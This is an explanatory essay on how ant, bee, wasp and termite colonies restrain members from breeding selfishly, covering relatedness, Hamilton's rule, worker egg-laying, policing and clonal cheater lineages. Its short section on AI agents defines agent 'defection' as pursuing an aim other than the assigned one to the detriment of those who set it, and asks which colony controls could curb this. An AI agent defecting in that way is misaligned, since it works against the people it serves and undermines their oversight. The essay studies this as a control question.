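# How insect colonies keep their members from defecting, and what this suggests for controlling AI agents

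## Insect colonies, their castes and what counts as defection

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, which means they live in colonies where a few members breed and the others mainly help them to breed. Each member belongs to a caste, a class with its own role and often its own body form. Queens lay the eggs, workers build the nest, gather food and raise the young, and some species also have soldiers. Eusocial insects have been very successful. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) cites one Amazonian forest where social insects make up four-fifths of all insect biomass. Eusociality is also a puzzle, because natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and most colony members leave none, though many of them could.

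### A honeybee colony and a termite colony

A honeybee hive holds a single queen, up to 60,000 workers (all female) and some males, the drones. The queen lays about 1,500 eggs on a summer day, according to the entomologist Thomas Seeley, as cited in Milius's *Book Review* of his *Honeybee Democracy*. The workers do everything else, including cleaning, building comb and defending the hive. Their jobs change with age, with young bees nursing the larvae and old ones foraging. About 15 per cent of bees ever guard the entrance, according to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* (Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025). Guards have the same body as any other worker, and honeybees have no separate soldier form. When a large animal attacks, the guards release an alarm scent that can bring out hundreds of stinging bees.

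Termites are, in effect, social cockroaches, and they evolved colony life independently of the ants they resemble. A termite queen lives with a king, and the workers and soldiers usually include both sexes. *Macrotermes bellicosus* is an African species that farms fungus and builds tall spires of earth. Its nests hold one royal pair and up to a million workers and soldiers, according to *You don’t have the guts*, a study of the species' gut fungi. Queens of fungus-growing termites can lay 40,000 eggs a day, according to the review *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* (Korb, 2008).

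Many termites live inside the piece of wood they eat. Their helpers are immature insects that seem to do little nursing, which is why Korb calls them "false workers". Each can become a soldier, grow wings and leave to found a colony, or stay and inherit the breeding position. In other termites, the workers can breed only in an emergency, such as the death of the king or queen, and in some they cannot breed at all. Revely, Eggleton and colleagues (2024) distinguish all of these cases in *The diversity of social complexity in termites*.

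### Unmated mothers and lopsided families

Ants, bees and wasps belong to one insect order, the Hymenoptera, with an unusual way of determining sex. A fertilised egg becomes a female, who has two sets of chromosomes. An unfertilised egg becomes a male, who has one set, all of it from his mother. This system, haplodiploidy, matters a great deal for colony life because a worker who cannot mate can still have sons. All she needs is working ovaries, and workers in most species have them. (In the Cape honeybee of South Africa she can even have daughters: more than 99 per cent of the unfertilised eggs that its workers lay become female, as *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* records.)

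Workers do use this ability, but they rarely produce most of the males. *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* counts 90 species whose workers have functional ovaries; in 69 of them, workers produce some males even when the nest has a queen. But Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, surveyed 50 such species and found that workers produced more than half of the males in fewer than a tenth of them.

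Haplodiploidy also makes relatedness uneven within a family. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene. Within a family, r is the chance that a worker's relative inherited the same copy of a gene picked at random from that worker.

A worker shares, on average, 0.75 of her genes with a full sister. Half of the worker's genes came from her father, who had only one set and passed all of it to every daughter, so her sister has those too. The other half came from their mother, and the sister has each of these with a chance of one half, which adds 0.25 to the 0.5 from the father. A brother has no father, so he has none of the worker's paternal genes and each of her maternal genes with a chance of one half, which gives 0.25. The worker's own son receives a random half of her genes, or 0.5. Her full sister's son receives a random half of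 the sister's genes, which gives half of 0.75, or 0.375. *Nest wax triggers worker reproduction in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* uses these same values for males in a colony whose queen mated once.

| The worker's relative | Ants, bees and wasps, sisters with the same father | Ants, bees and wasps, sisters with different fathers | Termites, one king and one queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
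| Own son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brother | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sister's son | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

How closely workers are related depends on how many times their queen mates. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most of her workers are half-sisters, and *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, gives the average relatedness among them as only 0.3. However often the queen mates, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers. She is also more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers if the queen mated once, but less closely if the sisters have different fathers. This lower relatedness is one reason honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs.

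In termites, by contrast, both sexes grow from fertilised eggs and carry two sets of chromosomes (diploid, like humans). A termite in a family with one king and one queen is therefore as closely related to its siblings as it would be to its own offspring.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how selection can favour an animal that gives up offspring. A gene spreads through its bearer's young, but it also spreads through the young of relatives who carry copies. Inclusive fitness adds the two together: an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule follows from it. Selection favours helping when

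rB > C

where C is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and r is the relatedness between the two.

Suppose an insect gives up two offspring to help a full sibling (r = 0.5) breed. Selection favours the help if the sibling raises five extra young, because rB is then 2.5, which is more than 2, but not if it raises only three, because rB is then 1.5.

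When a worker helps her mother, it is easier to compare the siblings she raises with the offspring she forgoes. Hamilton noticed that a bee or wasp related to her sisters by 0.75 and to her own daughters by 0.5 would do better to raise a sister than a daughter. For a while this seemed to explain why so many haplodiploid insects are social and why all their workers are female. The explanation has not held up well, because queens also have sons, and a worker who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers is related to them by 0.5 on average, the same as to her own young. Strassmann and Queller also point out that most haplodiploid insects never became social, while the diploid termites did.

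The explanation therefore depends on B and C, and a helper must add more young to the colony than she could raise alone. Strassmann and Queller describe two ways this can happen. In "fortress defence", the family lives in a safe place that contains its food, such as a log, and offspring that stay avoid the danger of leaving. In "life insurance", which fits ants, bees and wasps better, the young are helpless and foraging is dangerous. If a lone mother dies, her whole brood is lost, but if a daughter has stayed and one of them dies, the other can finish raising the brood.

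A worker's position is still worse than a queen's. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, imagine a queen and a worker who swap roles. If the breeder produces f offspring and relatedness is r, the worker who takes over gains f and loses the rf she had been getting by helping. With r at 0.5, breeding is worth twice as much to her as helping. The gap widens with the size of the colony, and in a termite nest with over a million workers each worker's inclusive fitness is less than 0.0001 per cent of the queen's. A worker may well do better by helping than by breeding alone, but she would do better still by breeding with helpers, and this creates the temptation to defect.

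Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues argued that inclusive fitness cannot explain such extreme divisions of labour and proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which credits an animal with all of its own young, including those it owes to help from others, as well as the young its own help adds elsewhere. Wild and West replied that this counts the same young twice. In the example above, where helping adds three young and gives up two, double counting would make the help look worthwhile because 3 is more than 2, although selection would oppose it. Fromhage and Jennions acknowledge the problem and offer a correction, but Wild and West think the corrected measure has no advantage over Hamilton's version. Their case looks sound, and it leaves Hamilton's rule unchanged.

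### How an insect can defect

In an insect colony, defection means breeding for oneself in a way that harms the colony. The simplest form is a worker laying eggs. Workers that lay eggs do less work, and if every worker did so, the colony would starve. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay eggs in honeybee colonies with a queen.

A female can also defect much earlier, as a larva, by developing into a queen when the colony needs a worker. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, for example, raise queens and workers in identical cells on identical rations, and between 5 and 20 per cent of females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two new ones a year. The surplus queens cannot work, and the workers kill them.

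Colony members may also compete for the queen's position. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, which makes most sense late in the season, when the colony will soon die and she will produce no more workers. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, which has no separate queen form, a worker may try to overthrow the breeding female. Some wasps wait their turn instead. Females of the Malaysian wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata* inherit the breeding position in order of arrival at the nest, and a female who reaches second place starts to work less hard, saving her effort for when she can lay eggs.

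Finally, a worker can leave and breed in another colony. *Social Context and Reproductive Potential Affect Worker Reproductive Decisions* (Yagound, Blacher and colleagues, 2012) collects the known cases. The sons of intruding workers made up 2.1 per cent of males in the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*, and 22.5 per cent in colonies of the dwarf honeybee *Apis florea* that had permanently lost their queen.

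They also let bumblebee workers develop their ovaries away from any queen, then put some back into their mother's colony and others into a stranger's. A week later, 84 per cent of the bees in foreign nests had developed ovaries, compared with 55.6 per cent of those sent home. Removing the foreign queen made no difference, and workers who were infertile on arrival stayed infertile. This roughly fits Hamilton's rule, since a worker among strangers has no relatives to harm. It was a small laboratory experiment, though, with six colonies in each condition and 20 resident workers in each colony.

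### The queen gives no orders

All these defections are about reproduction. A worker who kills the queen gets the chance to have sons, but she doesn't gain control over the other workers, because the queen never controlled them.

People took a long time to accept that the queen does not rule the colony. Virgil wrote of a bee king whose subjects died for him in battle, and Shakespeare gave the hive an emperor with magistrates and merchants under him. The Spanish writer Luis Mendez de Torres observed in 1586 that the supposed king was female, but people went on believing that she ruled. Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, describes her as "an oversized individual that lays eggs". He argues that central control of a large group needs a centre that receives information from everywhere, works out what to do and sends instructions back. No insect colony has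 a communication network that could do this, and no insect could process the information.

Colonies coordinate through local contact. Honeybees, for example, adjust how they collect and process nectar without any bee needing to know how much the hive holds. A forager who comes home with nectar hands it to a receiving bee. If the colony is short of nectar, receivers crowd near the entrance, so she unloads quickly, and the short wait prompts her to dance more vigorously and recruit more foragers. If nectar is coming in too fast, she has to queue, and she performs a different dance that sends other workers to help with processing.

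This can work well in place of leadership. *Can leaderless societies get stuff done?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes a mathematical model of a bee colony by Zachary Kilpatrick and colleagues. In the model, colonies did equally well whether a coordinator assigned the jobs or each bee followed its own tolerance for risk, and the leaderless colonies coped better with the loss of individuals. Real leaderless groups sometimes go wrong. Seeley mentions army ants that followed one another in a circle for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion.

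Some species with small colonies are partial exceptions. The queen of the sweat bee *Lasioglossum zephyrum* leads foragers to particular cells to deposit their pollen. This makes the work more efficient, but it also gives her control over whose eggs the colony raises, because the foragers have fewer chances to lay.

### The colony as a divided organism

Strassmann and Queller argue that nearly all the parts of an organism work towards its survival and reproduction, which they call a complexity of purpose ("purpose" is a metaphor, since natural selection does not plan). A flock of birds is also complex, but its members compete for food and mates and hide behind each other from predators, so it has a complexity of cross-purpose.

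An insect colony is much closer to being an organism. The nectar system makes sense only as something that serves the whole colony. But the colony's members move about separately and do not share all their genes, and these genetic differences leave room for conflict. In a well-documented case, workers of the ant *Formica exsecta* whose mother mated once kill many of her male larvae, because the workers are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers. Leafcutter ants of the genus *Atta* live in colonies of millions with a single queen, and the colony dies when she does. A spare queen would prevent this, but Strassmann and Queller suggest that rivalry between queens might do more harm than a spare would prevent. This explanation is conjecture. Ordinary bodies also contain conflict, since some stretches of DNA copy themselves at the expense of the animal that carries them.

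### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a task and can take many steps without a person. It may pass part of the task to a subagent. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a subagent in Claude Code, its programming tool, as a separate instance of the model that does its piece of work and returns only the result. Each subagent can have its own tools and permissions. A run lasts from the start of an agent's task until its budget or task ends. An agent defects when it pursues an aim other than the one it was given, to the detriment of the people who gave it. Insect colonies limit defection through kinship, policing, control over who becomes a queen, sterility, chemical signals and perhaps short lives. Which of these could work on AI agents?

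## How much restraint kinship alone produces

If no member of a colony destroyed workers' eggs or attacked workers for laying them, some workers would still not lay, because a worker who lays does less for the colony, which harms her relatives. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated that in this case 14 per cent of workers would lay if the queen had mated once, and more than half would in a honeybee hive, where at most one in a thousand actually does.

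### The share of workers who should lay

In a hypothetical colony, e workers only lay eggs and the other w workers do all the work. The layers' eggs become males, and the colony can feed only so many, so one layer's sons take the places of other males. Now one more worker stops working and starts to lay.

She gains sons. The layers share the production of males between them, so she gets about 1/e of it, and in each of those places her son replaces an average male of the colony. Her gain is

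(1/e) × (r_son − r_male)

where r_son is her relatedness to her own son and r_male is her relatedness to the average male.

She also costs the colony her labour. With one worker fewer out of w, it raises about 1/w fewer young, and these would have included new queens as well as males. The new queens are her sisters. Her loss is

(1/w) × (r_sister + r_male)

Laying pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss. It pays well when few others do it. As more workers lay, each layer's share of the males shrinks, and each remaining worker matters more to the colony. Eventually the gain and the loss are equal, and setting them equal gives the share of workers who lay at that point:

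e/(e + w) = (r_son − r_male)/(r_son + r_sister)

A honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so in a large colony a few thousand laying workers would lay far more eggs than the queen, and nearly all the males would be workers' sons. To any one worker, the average male would then be a sister's son.

The values for males in the previous section's table need rescaling if workers lay the male eggs. The table puts a worker's relatedness to her own son at 0.5, but all of his genes come from her, so the value could equally be 1. The right number depends on how much a male contributes to later generations compared with a female. If queens lay all the male eggs, a male can pass on his genes only through the queens he fathers, so he counts for half as much as a female and 0.5 is correct. If workers lay the male eggs, his worker daughters also have sons who carry his genes. He then counts for as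 much as a female, and every male value in the table doubles. A worker's own son becomes 1 and her full sister's son becomes 0.75, the same as the sister herself. Biologists call relatedness adjusted in this way life-for-life relatedness.

The values for females stay as they were. So r_son is 1, while r_male and r_sister both equal r, the ordinary relatedness among workers, and the share of workers who lay is

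(1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the queen mated once, r is 0.75 and the share is 0.25/1.75, or 14 per cent. With two mates, r is 0.5 and the share is 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent. With the honeybee's ten mates, r is 0.3 and the share is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent.

In a colony of 1,000 workers with a once-mated queen, whether a worker benefits from laying eggs depends on how many others already lay. If 50 workers lay, one more gains 0.25/50, or 0.005, and loses 1.5/950, or about 0.0016, so she does better by laying. If 300 lay, she gains about 0.0008 and loses about 0.0021, so she does better by not laying. The gain and loss are equal at about 143 laying workers.

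Kinship therefore produces considerable restraint. If r were zero, the formula predicts that every worker would lay eggs and the colony would starve. But kinship alone falls far short of explaining the restraint of honeybee workers.

One might suspect the assumption about costs. The calculation treats colony output as falling in proportion to the number of layers, and perhaps each layer does more damage than that. Layers certainly don't pull their weight: in queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp, observers never saw laying workers forage, and only rarely saw them feed larvae. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, let the damage vary. They set colony output at (1 − z)^k, where z is the share of workers who lay and a larger k means a steeper loss. The formula for a large colony then becomes

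(1 − r)/(1 + (2k − 1)r)

which is the earlier one when k is 1. Setting k at 2 still leaves 37 per cent of honeybee workers laying. To bring the figure down to the observed 0.1 per cent, k would have to be above 1,100, and a single layer among every thousand workers would then cost the colony more than two-thirds of its output. Nothing suggests damage on that scale.

### Colonies that have lost their queen

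A honeybee colony that loses its queen and cannot replace her is a natural test of how much restraint kinship alone produces. The workers stop destroying each other's eggs, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. Between 36 and 40 per cent of workers in these colonies lay eggs, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in colonies with a queen.

The predicted 54 per cent applies to a colony with a queen and no policing, so Ratnieks and Wenseleers are wrong to compare it with the 40 per cent and call the two close. A queenless colony has no source of fertilised eggs, so in most species it cannot raise new queens, and a worker who stops working reduces only its output of males. Her loss falls to r_male/w. Wenseleers and colleagues show in their earlier, fuller model that the share of layers then becomes 1 − r, or 70 per cent for the honeybee.

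| Species | r among workers | Predicted, queen but no policing | Observed, with queen | Predicted, no queen | Observed, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.3 | 54% | 0.01–0.1% | 70% | 36–40% |
| Common wasp | 0.5 | 33% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 14% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

The honeybee and the common wasp have only about half as many egg-laying workers as the queenless formula predicts. The formula would fit if the harm to the colony rose more steeply with the number of laying workers, with k at 3 for the wasp and around 4 for the honeybee, but these values are chosen to fit. The paper wasp matches both predictions exactly, though at least one of the matches is probably luck. The formula for colonies with a queen assumes a very large colony and no policing, whereas paper wasps live in small colonies, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite evidence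 that the queen of this species kills up to 70 per cent of the workers' eggs.

The test does support the rougher claim that relatives left to themselves lay far more eggs than the colony can use. If a honeybee colony raises 50 males a day and each laying worker produces ten eggs, five laying workers would be enough. In queenless colonies, thousands of workers lay, and they leave several eggs in a cell that has room for only one male.

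Losing the queen changes several things at once, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them had restrained the workers. Laying does less harm once the queen is gone, but that can't be the main reason more workers lay, since it would raise the honeybee figure only from 54 to 70 per cent. The remaining explanations are that the queen's scent suppressed the workers' ovaries directly or that policing made laying pointless. Wenseleers and colleagues favour policing. They think the scent only signals that the queen is alive, and that workers respond in whatever way serves their own interests.

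### Why closer relatives sometimes lay more

If kinship restrains workers, a smaller share of them should lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) tested this in nine wasp species and the honeybee. The prediction held in queenless colonies, but when a queen was present, the species with the most closely related workers had the largest share of laying workers. In the three species above, the share of workers that lay eggs when a queen is present also rises with relatedness, from at most 0.1 per cent to 1 and then 14 per cent.

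Relatedness affects laying in two opposing ways, so the second result is consistent with Hamilton's rule, even though it would look like evidence against the rule on its own. Low relatedness makes a worker more inclined to lay, but it usually arises because the queen mated with several males, which also gives workers a reason to destroy each other's eggs. Laying then seldom succeeds, so few workers attempt it. When the queen is gone, this policing stops and the direct effect of kinship becomes visible.

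This fits both halves of the data, although ten species, nine of them wasps, make a small sample. The theory was also challenged by a population-genetics model in which single mating by the queen had no consistent effect on whether workers evolve voluntary sterility. Davies and Gardner, in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked that model with looser genetic assumptions and concluded that single mating does favour sterility, as Hamilton's rule suggests.

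### Ants that are clones

When r is 1, its maximum, both formulas give zero. They describe workers who have sons, whereas workers in clonal species have daughters, but the reasoning carries over. A clone's own daughter and her nestmate's daughter have the same genes, so she gains nothing by replacing her nestmate's daughter with her own, and the colony still loses her labour. Some clones have to lay, so the prediction is only that none should evolve to lay at the colony's expense.

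The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, comes very close to this limit. It has no queens, and its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into daughters. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* gives the relatedness within a colony as 0.996. (The species is not perfectly asexual. Lacy, Châline and Kronauer (2026), in *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant*, traced one line to a mating between two others within the past few hundred years, but such events are too rare to matter inside a colony.)

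Even so, these ants kill each other over reproduction. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) reports observations of eleven colonies over 13 months, and uses an older name for the species, *Cerapachys biroi*. Several ants would drag a nestmate out of the nest and hold her down by her outstretched legs. They would bite and sting her for hours or days, and many victims died.

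The timing of the attacks helps explain them. A colony alternates between an 18-day laying phase, in which the ants stay in the nest, and a 16-day foraging phase, in which they raid other ants' nests to feed the larvae. Teseo and colleagues showed that the larvae drive this cycle. When they split stock colonies into groups with and without larvae, the ants developed their ovaries only in the groups without larvae. Of the 167 attacks they could place in the cycle, 85 per cent fell in the foraging phase, when no ant should be laying. Yet the victims' ovaries were as well developed as those of normal ants in the laying phase. Nearly all the victims belonged to a more fertile type that makes up about 5 per cent of a colony, and they were about a month old, in the first foraging phase after their ovaries became active.

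### Conflict and malfunction

A colony might punish a breeder because of a conflict of interest, in which her genes benefit at the expense of her nestmates' genes. This happens when a honeybee worker raises a son in place of a brother. The colony might also punish a breeder that has malfunctioned by failing to respond to a signal. Her breeding then benefits nobody, and her relatives remove her because she disrupts the colony.

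The evidence from the raider ant points to malfunction rather than cheating. In eight colonies, attackers and victims were identical at every genetic marker Teseo and colleagues tested. Two more colonies contained two genotypes that differed very slightly, but neither was over-represented among the victims. The timing also doesn't fit cheating well. An ant from a selfish line would do better to lay extra eggs in the laying phase, when every ant is laying, than in the foraging phase, when she stands out.

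A follow-up by the same team, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), supports and refines this reading. The team put healthy fertile ants into colonies in the foraging phase, and no resident attacked them, so active ovaries at the wrong time are not enough to provoke an attack. The ants that are attacked seem to have some other defect, probably an inability to respond to the larvae at all. In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Daniel Kronauer, one of the biologists involved, compared the executions to the immune system's destruction of cancer cells.

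The benefit of the killing to the colony is less certain. An ant with no larvae around her can lay within five to nine days, so a colony that ignored the cycle could produce more eggs. Such colonies have not replaced those that keep to it, so Teseo and colleagues infer that the cycle must be worth protecting. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the benefit.

An estimated 0.09 to 0.9 per cent of all individuals are attacked. This is at least as high as the share of honeybee workers that lay eggs in a colony with a queen, although the two figures measure different things. High relatedness removes the motive for defection, but it does not prevent ants from malfunctioning.

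### When a clone produces its own cheaters

A malfunction can also become hereditary, which makes it harder to distinguish from conflict. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes raider ants that grew wings as pupae and had larger eyes and more egg-producing tubes than normal workers, although the species has no queens. These mutants had appeared in a laboratory colony a few generations earlier, and their offspring had the same traits. Each mutant laid 0.43 eggs a day, compared with 0.19 for a normal ant. The mutants also did less of the foraging. In mixed colonies, mutant scouts started an average of 1.5 raids, compared with 6.75 for normal scouts. The researchers noticed no aggression from normal ants towards the mutants.

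The cause was probably a single genetic accident. Most ants of this line carry two different versions of a stretch of one chromosome, but the mutants have two copies of the same version. Across the rest of the genome, they are almost identical to their nestmates. Relatedness is an average over all genes, so ants with a relatedness near 1 can still differ at the few genes that determine who works and who lays. If a mutation in those genes makes its carriers lay more, selection can favour it no matter how similar the ants' other genes are.

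In this case the mutants gained little. Their larvae survived less well when competing with normal larvae, and many mutants died while emerging from the pupal skin. When mutants made up more than half of the pupae, about half of them died this way. Where they were a minority, their share of the new adults was no greater than their share of the colony.

The cheaters of the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* have done much better. This species also lacks queens and reproduces asexually, and its members normally lay eggs when young and work when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that do almost nothing except lay. Genetic tests in one population distinguished 30 genotypes, one of which consisted entirely of these large ants and remained so over four generations. This is a cheater lineage, a hereditary line whose members breed inside colonies but do little of the work. *Public goods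 dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013) reports that when cheaters and workers were kept together in the laboratory, the cheaters survived and reproduced better, but groups made up only of cheaters produced no offspring.

This does not contradict the prediction for r = 1, because asexual reproduction does not guarantee a colony of clones. Most colonies in that population contained more than one genotype, and *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* reports cooperation between unrelated ants in this species. The cheaters exploit ants whose genes differ from theirs, so their interests conflict.

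Theory expects a cheater lineage confined to one colony to be short-lived, because it would ruin its host and die with it. *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* estimates from genetic variation that a cheater lineage that moves between colonies has lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations.

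## Policing by nestmates and by the queen

The main reason so few honeybee workers lay eggs seems to be that other workers eat the eggs; kinship alone cannot explain why so few do. Eating the eggs is a form of policing. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* distinguishes egg policing, the destruction of eggs that workers have laid, from physical policing, in which nestmates attack a worker whose ovaries have become active. Depending on the species, the workers, the queen or both do the policing.

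### Eaten eggs and attacked layers

Ratnieks and Visscher demonstrated egg policing in honeybees in 1989. They put worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies into colonies with a queen, along with queen-laid eggs for comparison. They ran 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7 per cent) and 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent) remained, according to the table in Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006).

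More than half of the queen's eggs disappeared too, perhaps because moving them did some damage, so the effect of policing is best measured by comparing the survival rates of the two kinds of egg. A worker's egg was only 1.5 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's egg, which makes the policing 98.5 per cent effective. A three-day test, in which 80 per cent of the queen's eggs survived, gave almost the same result, 97.7 per cent.

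The figure is similar in undisturbed hives. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) reports that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in a honeybee colony with a queen, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Policing must therefore remove more than 98 per cent of workers' eggs. The bees apparently recognise these eggs by smell. They have three days to remove an egg before it hatches, and after that they treat the sons of workers and queens alike.

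Egg policing doesn't prevent a worker from laying again, but attacking her can. When the queen of the ant *Harpegnathos saltator* dies, the workers duel and the winners begin to lay. Nestmates limit the number of layers by attacking workers with active ovaries, which can then shrink back (Liebig and colleagues 1999, cited by Ratnieks and Wenseleers). *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants* describes an experiment that used this response. The researchers moved established layers into colonies that already had breeders, and the layers turned back into workers under harsh policing.

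The attacks may have shortened the lives of both the former layers and their new nestmates. The former layers lived for a median of 188 days and the nestmates for 184, while ordinary workers lived for 217. The researchers suggest that stress in the colony might explain the difference, though they did not test this.

### Why a worker should police

A worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for a son of the queen. Whether this helps pass on the worker's own genes depends on how many males the queen mated with.

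Suppose k males each fathered an equal share of the workers. Another worker is then a full sister with probability 1/k, and a full sister's son has a relatedness of 0.375. Otherwise she is a half-sister, whose son has a relatedness of 0.125. The average relatedness to another worker's son is

0.375/k + 0.125(1 − 1/k) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

The queen's sons are the worker's brothers, with a relatedness of 0.25 whatever the value of k.

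- With one father, the average is 0.375. The worker is more closely related to the male she would destroy than to the one who would replace him, so on kinship grounds she should leave the egg alone.
- With two fathers, the average is 0.25, and the exchange makes no difference to her.
- With ten fathers, as in the honeybee, the average is 0.15. She gains 0.1 for every worker's son that a brother replaces.

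Kinship therefore favors policing when the workers have more than two fathers. If workers lay many of the male eggs, every male counts for more, as the previous section explained, but this raises both sides of the comparison equally, so the threshold stays the same. If some males father more of the workers than others, the queen needs more mates to reach the threshold.

A honeybee worker is still related to her own sons by 0.5, so she has a reason both to lay eggs and to eat other workers' eggs. She would do better to spare the sons of her full sisters, but Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, notes that workers cannot effectively tell closer from more distant relatives within a colony. To police, they only need to recognise whether a worker or the queen laid an egg.

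The queen gains from policing however many times she mated, because she is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by only 0.25.

### Relatedness or efficiency

Workers might also benefit from policing because it makes the colony more productive. If egg-laying workers deprive the colony of enough food and labour, a worker should police them even when she is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers.

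The costs do not have to be enormous. Consider a colony with a once-mated queen that raises 100 new queens and 100 males. If policing ensures that all the males are the queen's sons, these young are worth 75 + 25, or 100, to a worker, counting each by its relatedness. If all the males are workers' sons, the young are worth 75 + 37.5, or 112.5. Policing is worth keeping if the colony would raise at least a ninth fewer young without it. (This assumes that queens lay nearly all the male eggs in other colonies.)

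Physical policing has a clearer benefit than egg-eating, because a worker who stops laying after an attack may go back to work. Eating her eggs doesn't have that effect, but it can save the colony from feeding too many males.

Hammond and Keller compared the two explanations in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce most of them in species where they are more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, and few in species where the reverse is true. If efficiency determines it, there should be no such pattern. Across 16 ant, 20 bee and 14 wasp species, they found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males produced by workers, after allowing for similarities between closely related species. The trend was slightly in the opposite direction to the one the relatedness explanation predicts.

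In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) queens, for example, usually mate once, but the workers police each other anyway.

Comparisons within species also gave the relatedness explanation little support. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers appear to police only in colonies whose queen mated more than once, as the theory predicts, but in four ant species the origin of the males contradicted it. Workers in three of these ant species adjust the ratio of males to females according to relatedness, so they can evidently detect it, but they do not use it to decide who should have sons. Hammond and Keller also suspected that the published examples were biased, because researchers had first looked for policing in species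 where the theory predicted it.

A later analysis by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, summarised in their review, reached a different result. Among 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 per cent of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. In data on 48 species, worker policing was also more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons. Both results held after the same kind of correction for shared ancestry.

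The larger comparison is more persuasive on whether relatedness matters, because only seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species fell outside the group where kinship favours workers' sons, too few for a strong comparison. But despite the hundredfold difference, relatedness leaves much for efficiency to explain. The queen produces about 86 per cent of the males on average even where kinship favours workers' sons. Policing by queens and voluntary restraint by workers account for some of this, but in species such as the hornet, workers destroy one another's eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained.

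Two further explanations for policing have some support. Workers whose mother mated once may destroy male eggs to shift the colony's effort towards their more closely related sisters. Killing a male at the egg stage wastes very little food. Nonacs (2006), in *Nepotism and brood reliability in the suppression of worker reproduction*, considered the possibility that workers' eggs are less likely to survive, so that replacing them would help the colony however closely its members are related. The second explanation seems unlikely to apply to the honeybee, because workers do not selectively remove dead eggs laid by a queen, and queenless colonies successfully raise large batches of workers' sons.

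### Acquiescence

Policing removes eggs and also reduces the number of workers that try to lay. If nestmates eat nearly all of a worker's eggs, she gains almost nothing by laying, while her relatives still lose her labour, so natural selection favours workers that never activate their ovaries. Wenseleers and colleagues named this acquiescence. A worker doesn't need to have lost an egg, or to foresee losing one, to refrain from laying, because the change happens over many generations.

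Their model shows how effective the policing has to be. Suppose no worker in the colony lays and one begins. Let n be the number of workers, let q be the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays, and let S be the chance that a worker's egg survives compared with a queen's. Laying pays if

(S/q) × (r_son − r_brother) > (1/n) × (r_brother + r_sister)

The left side is the gain from replacing a few of the queen's sons with her own. The right side is the loss to the colony of one worker's labour. With relatednesses of 0.5 to sons and 0.25 to brothers, and r to sisters, this becomes

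S > (q/n) × (1 + 4r)

For the honeybee, Wenseleers and colleagues take n as 35,000, q as 25 and r as 0.3. With these values, workers stop benefiting from laying when fewer than 0.16 per cent of their eggs survive, so policing must be more than 99.8 per cent effective. The threshold is lower in smaller colonies, because each worker's labour is a larger share of the total. In the hornet, with 400 workers, it is 97.7 per cent.

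Policing in the honeybee has been measured at about 98.5 per cent effective, which lets through several times as many eggs as the required 99.8 per cent would. At the measured level, the full model predicts that nearly half the workers should still lay, so with these numbers it does not account for the honeybee.

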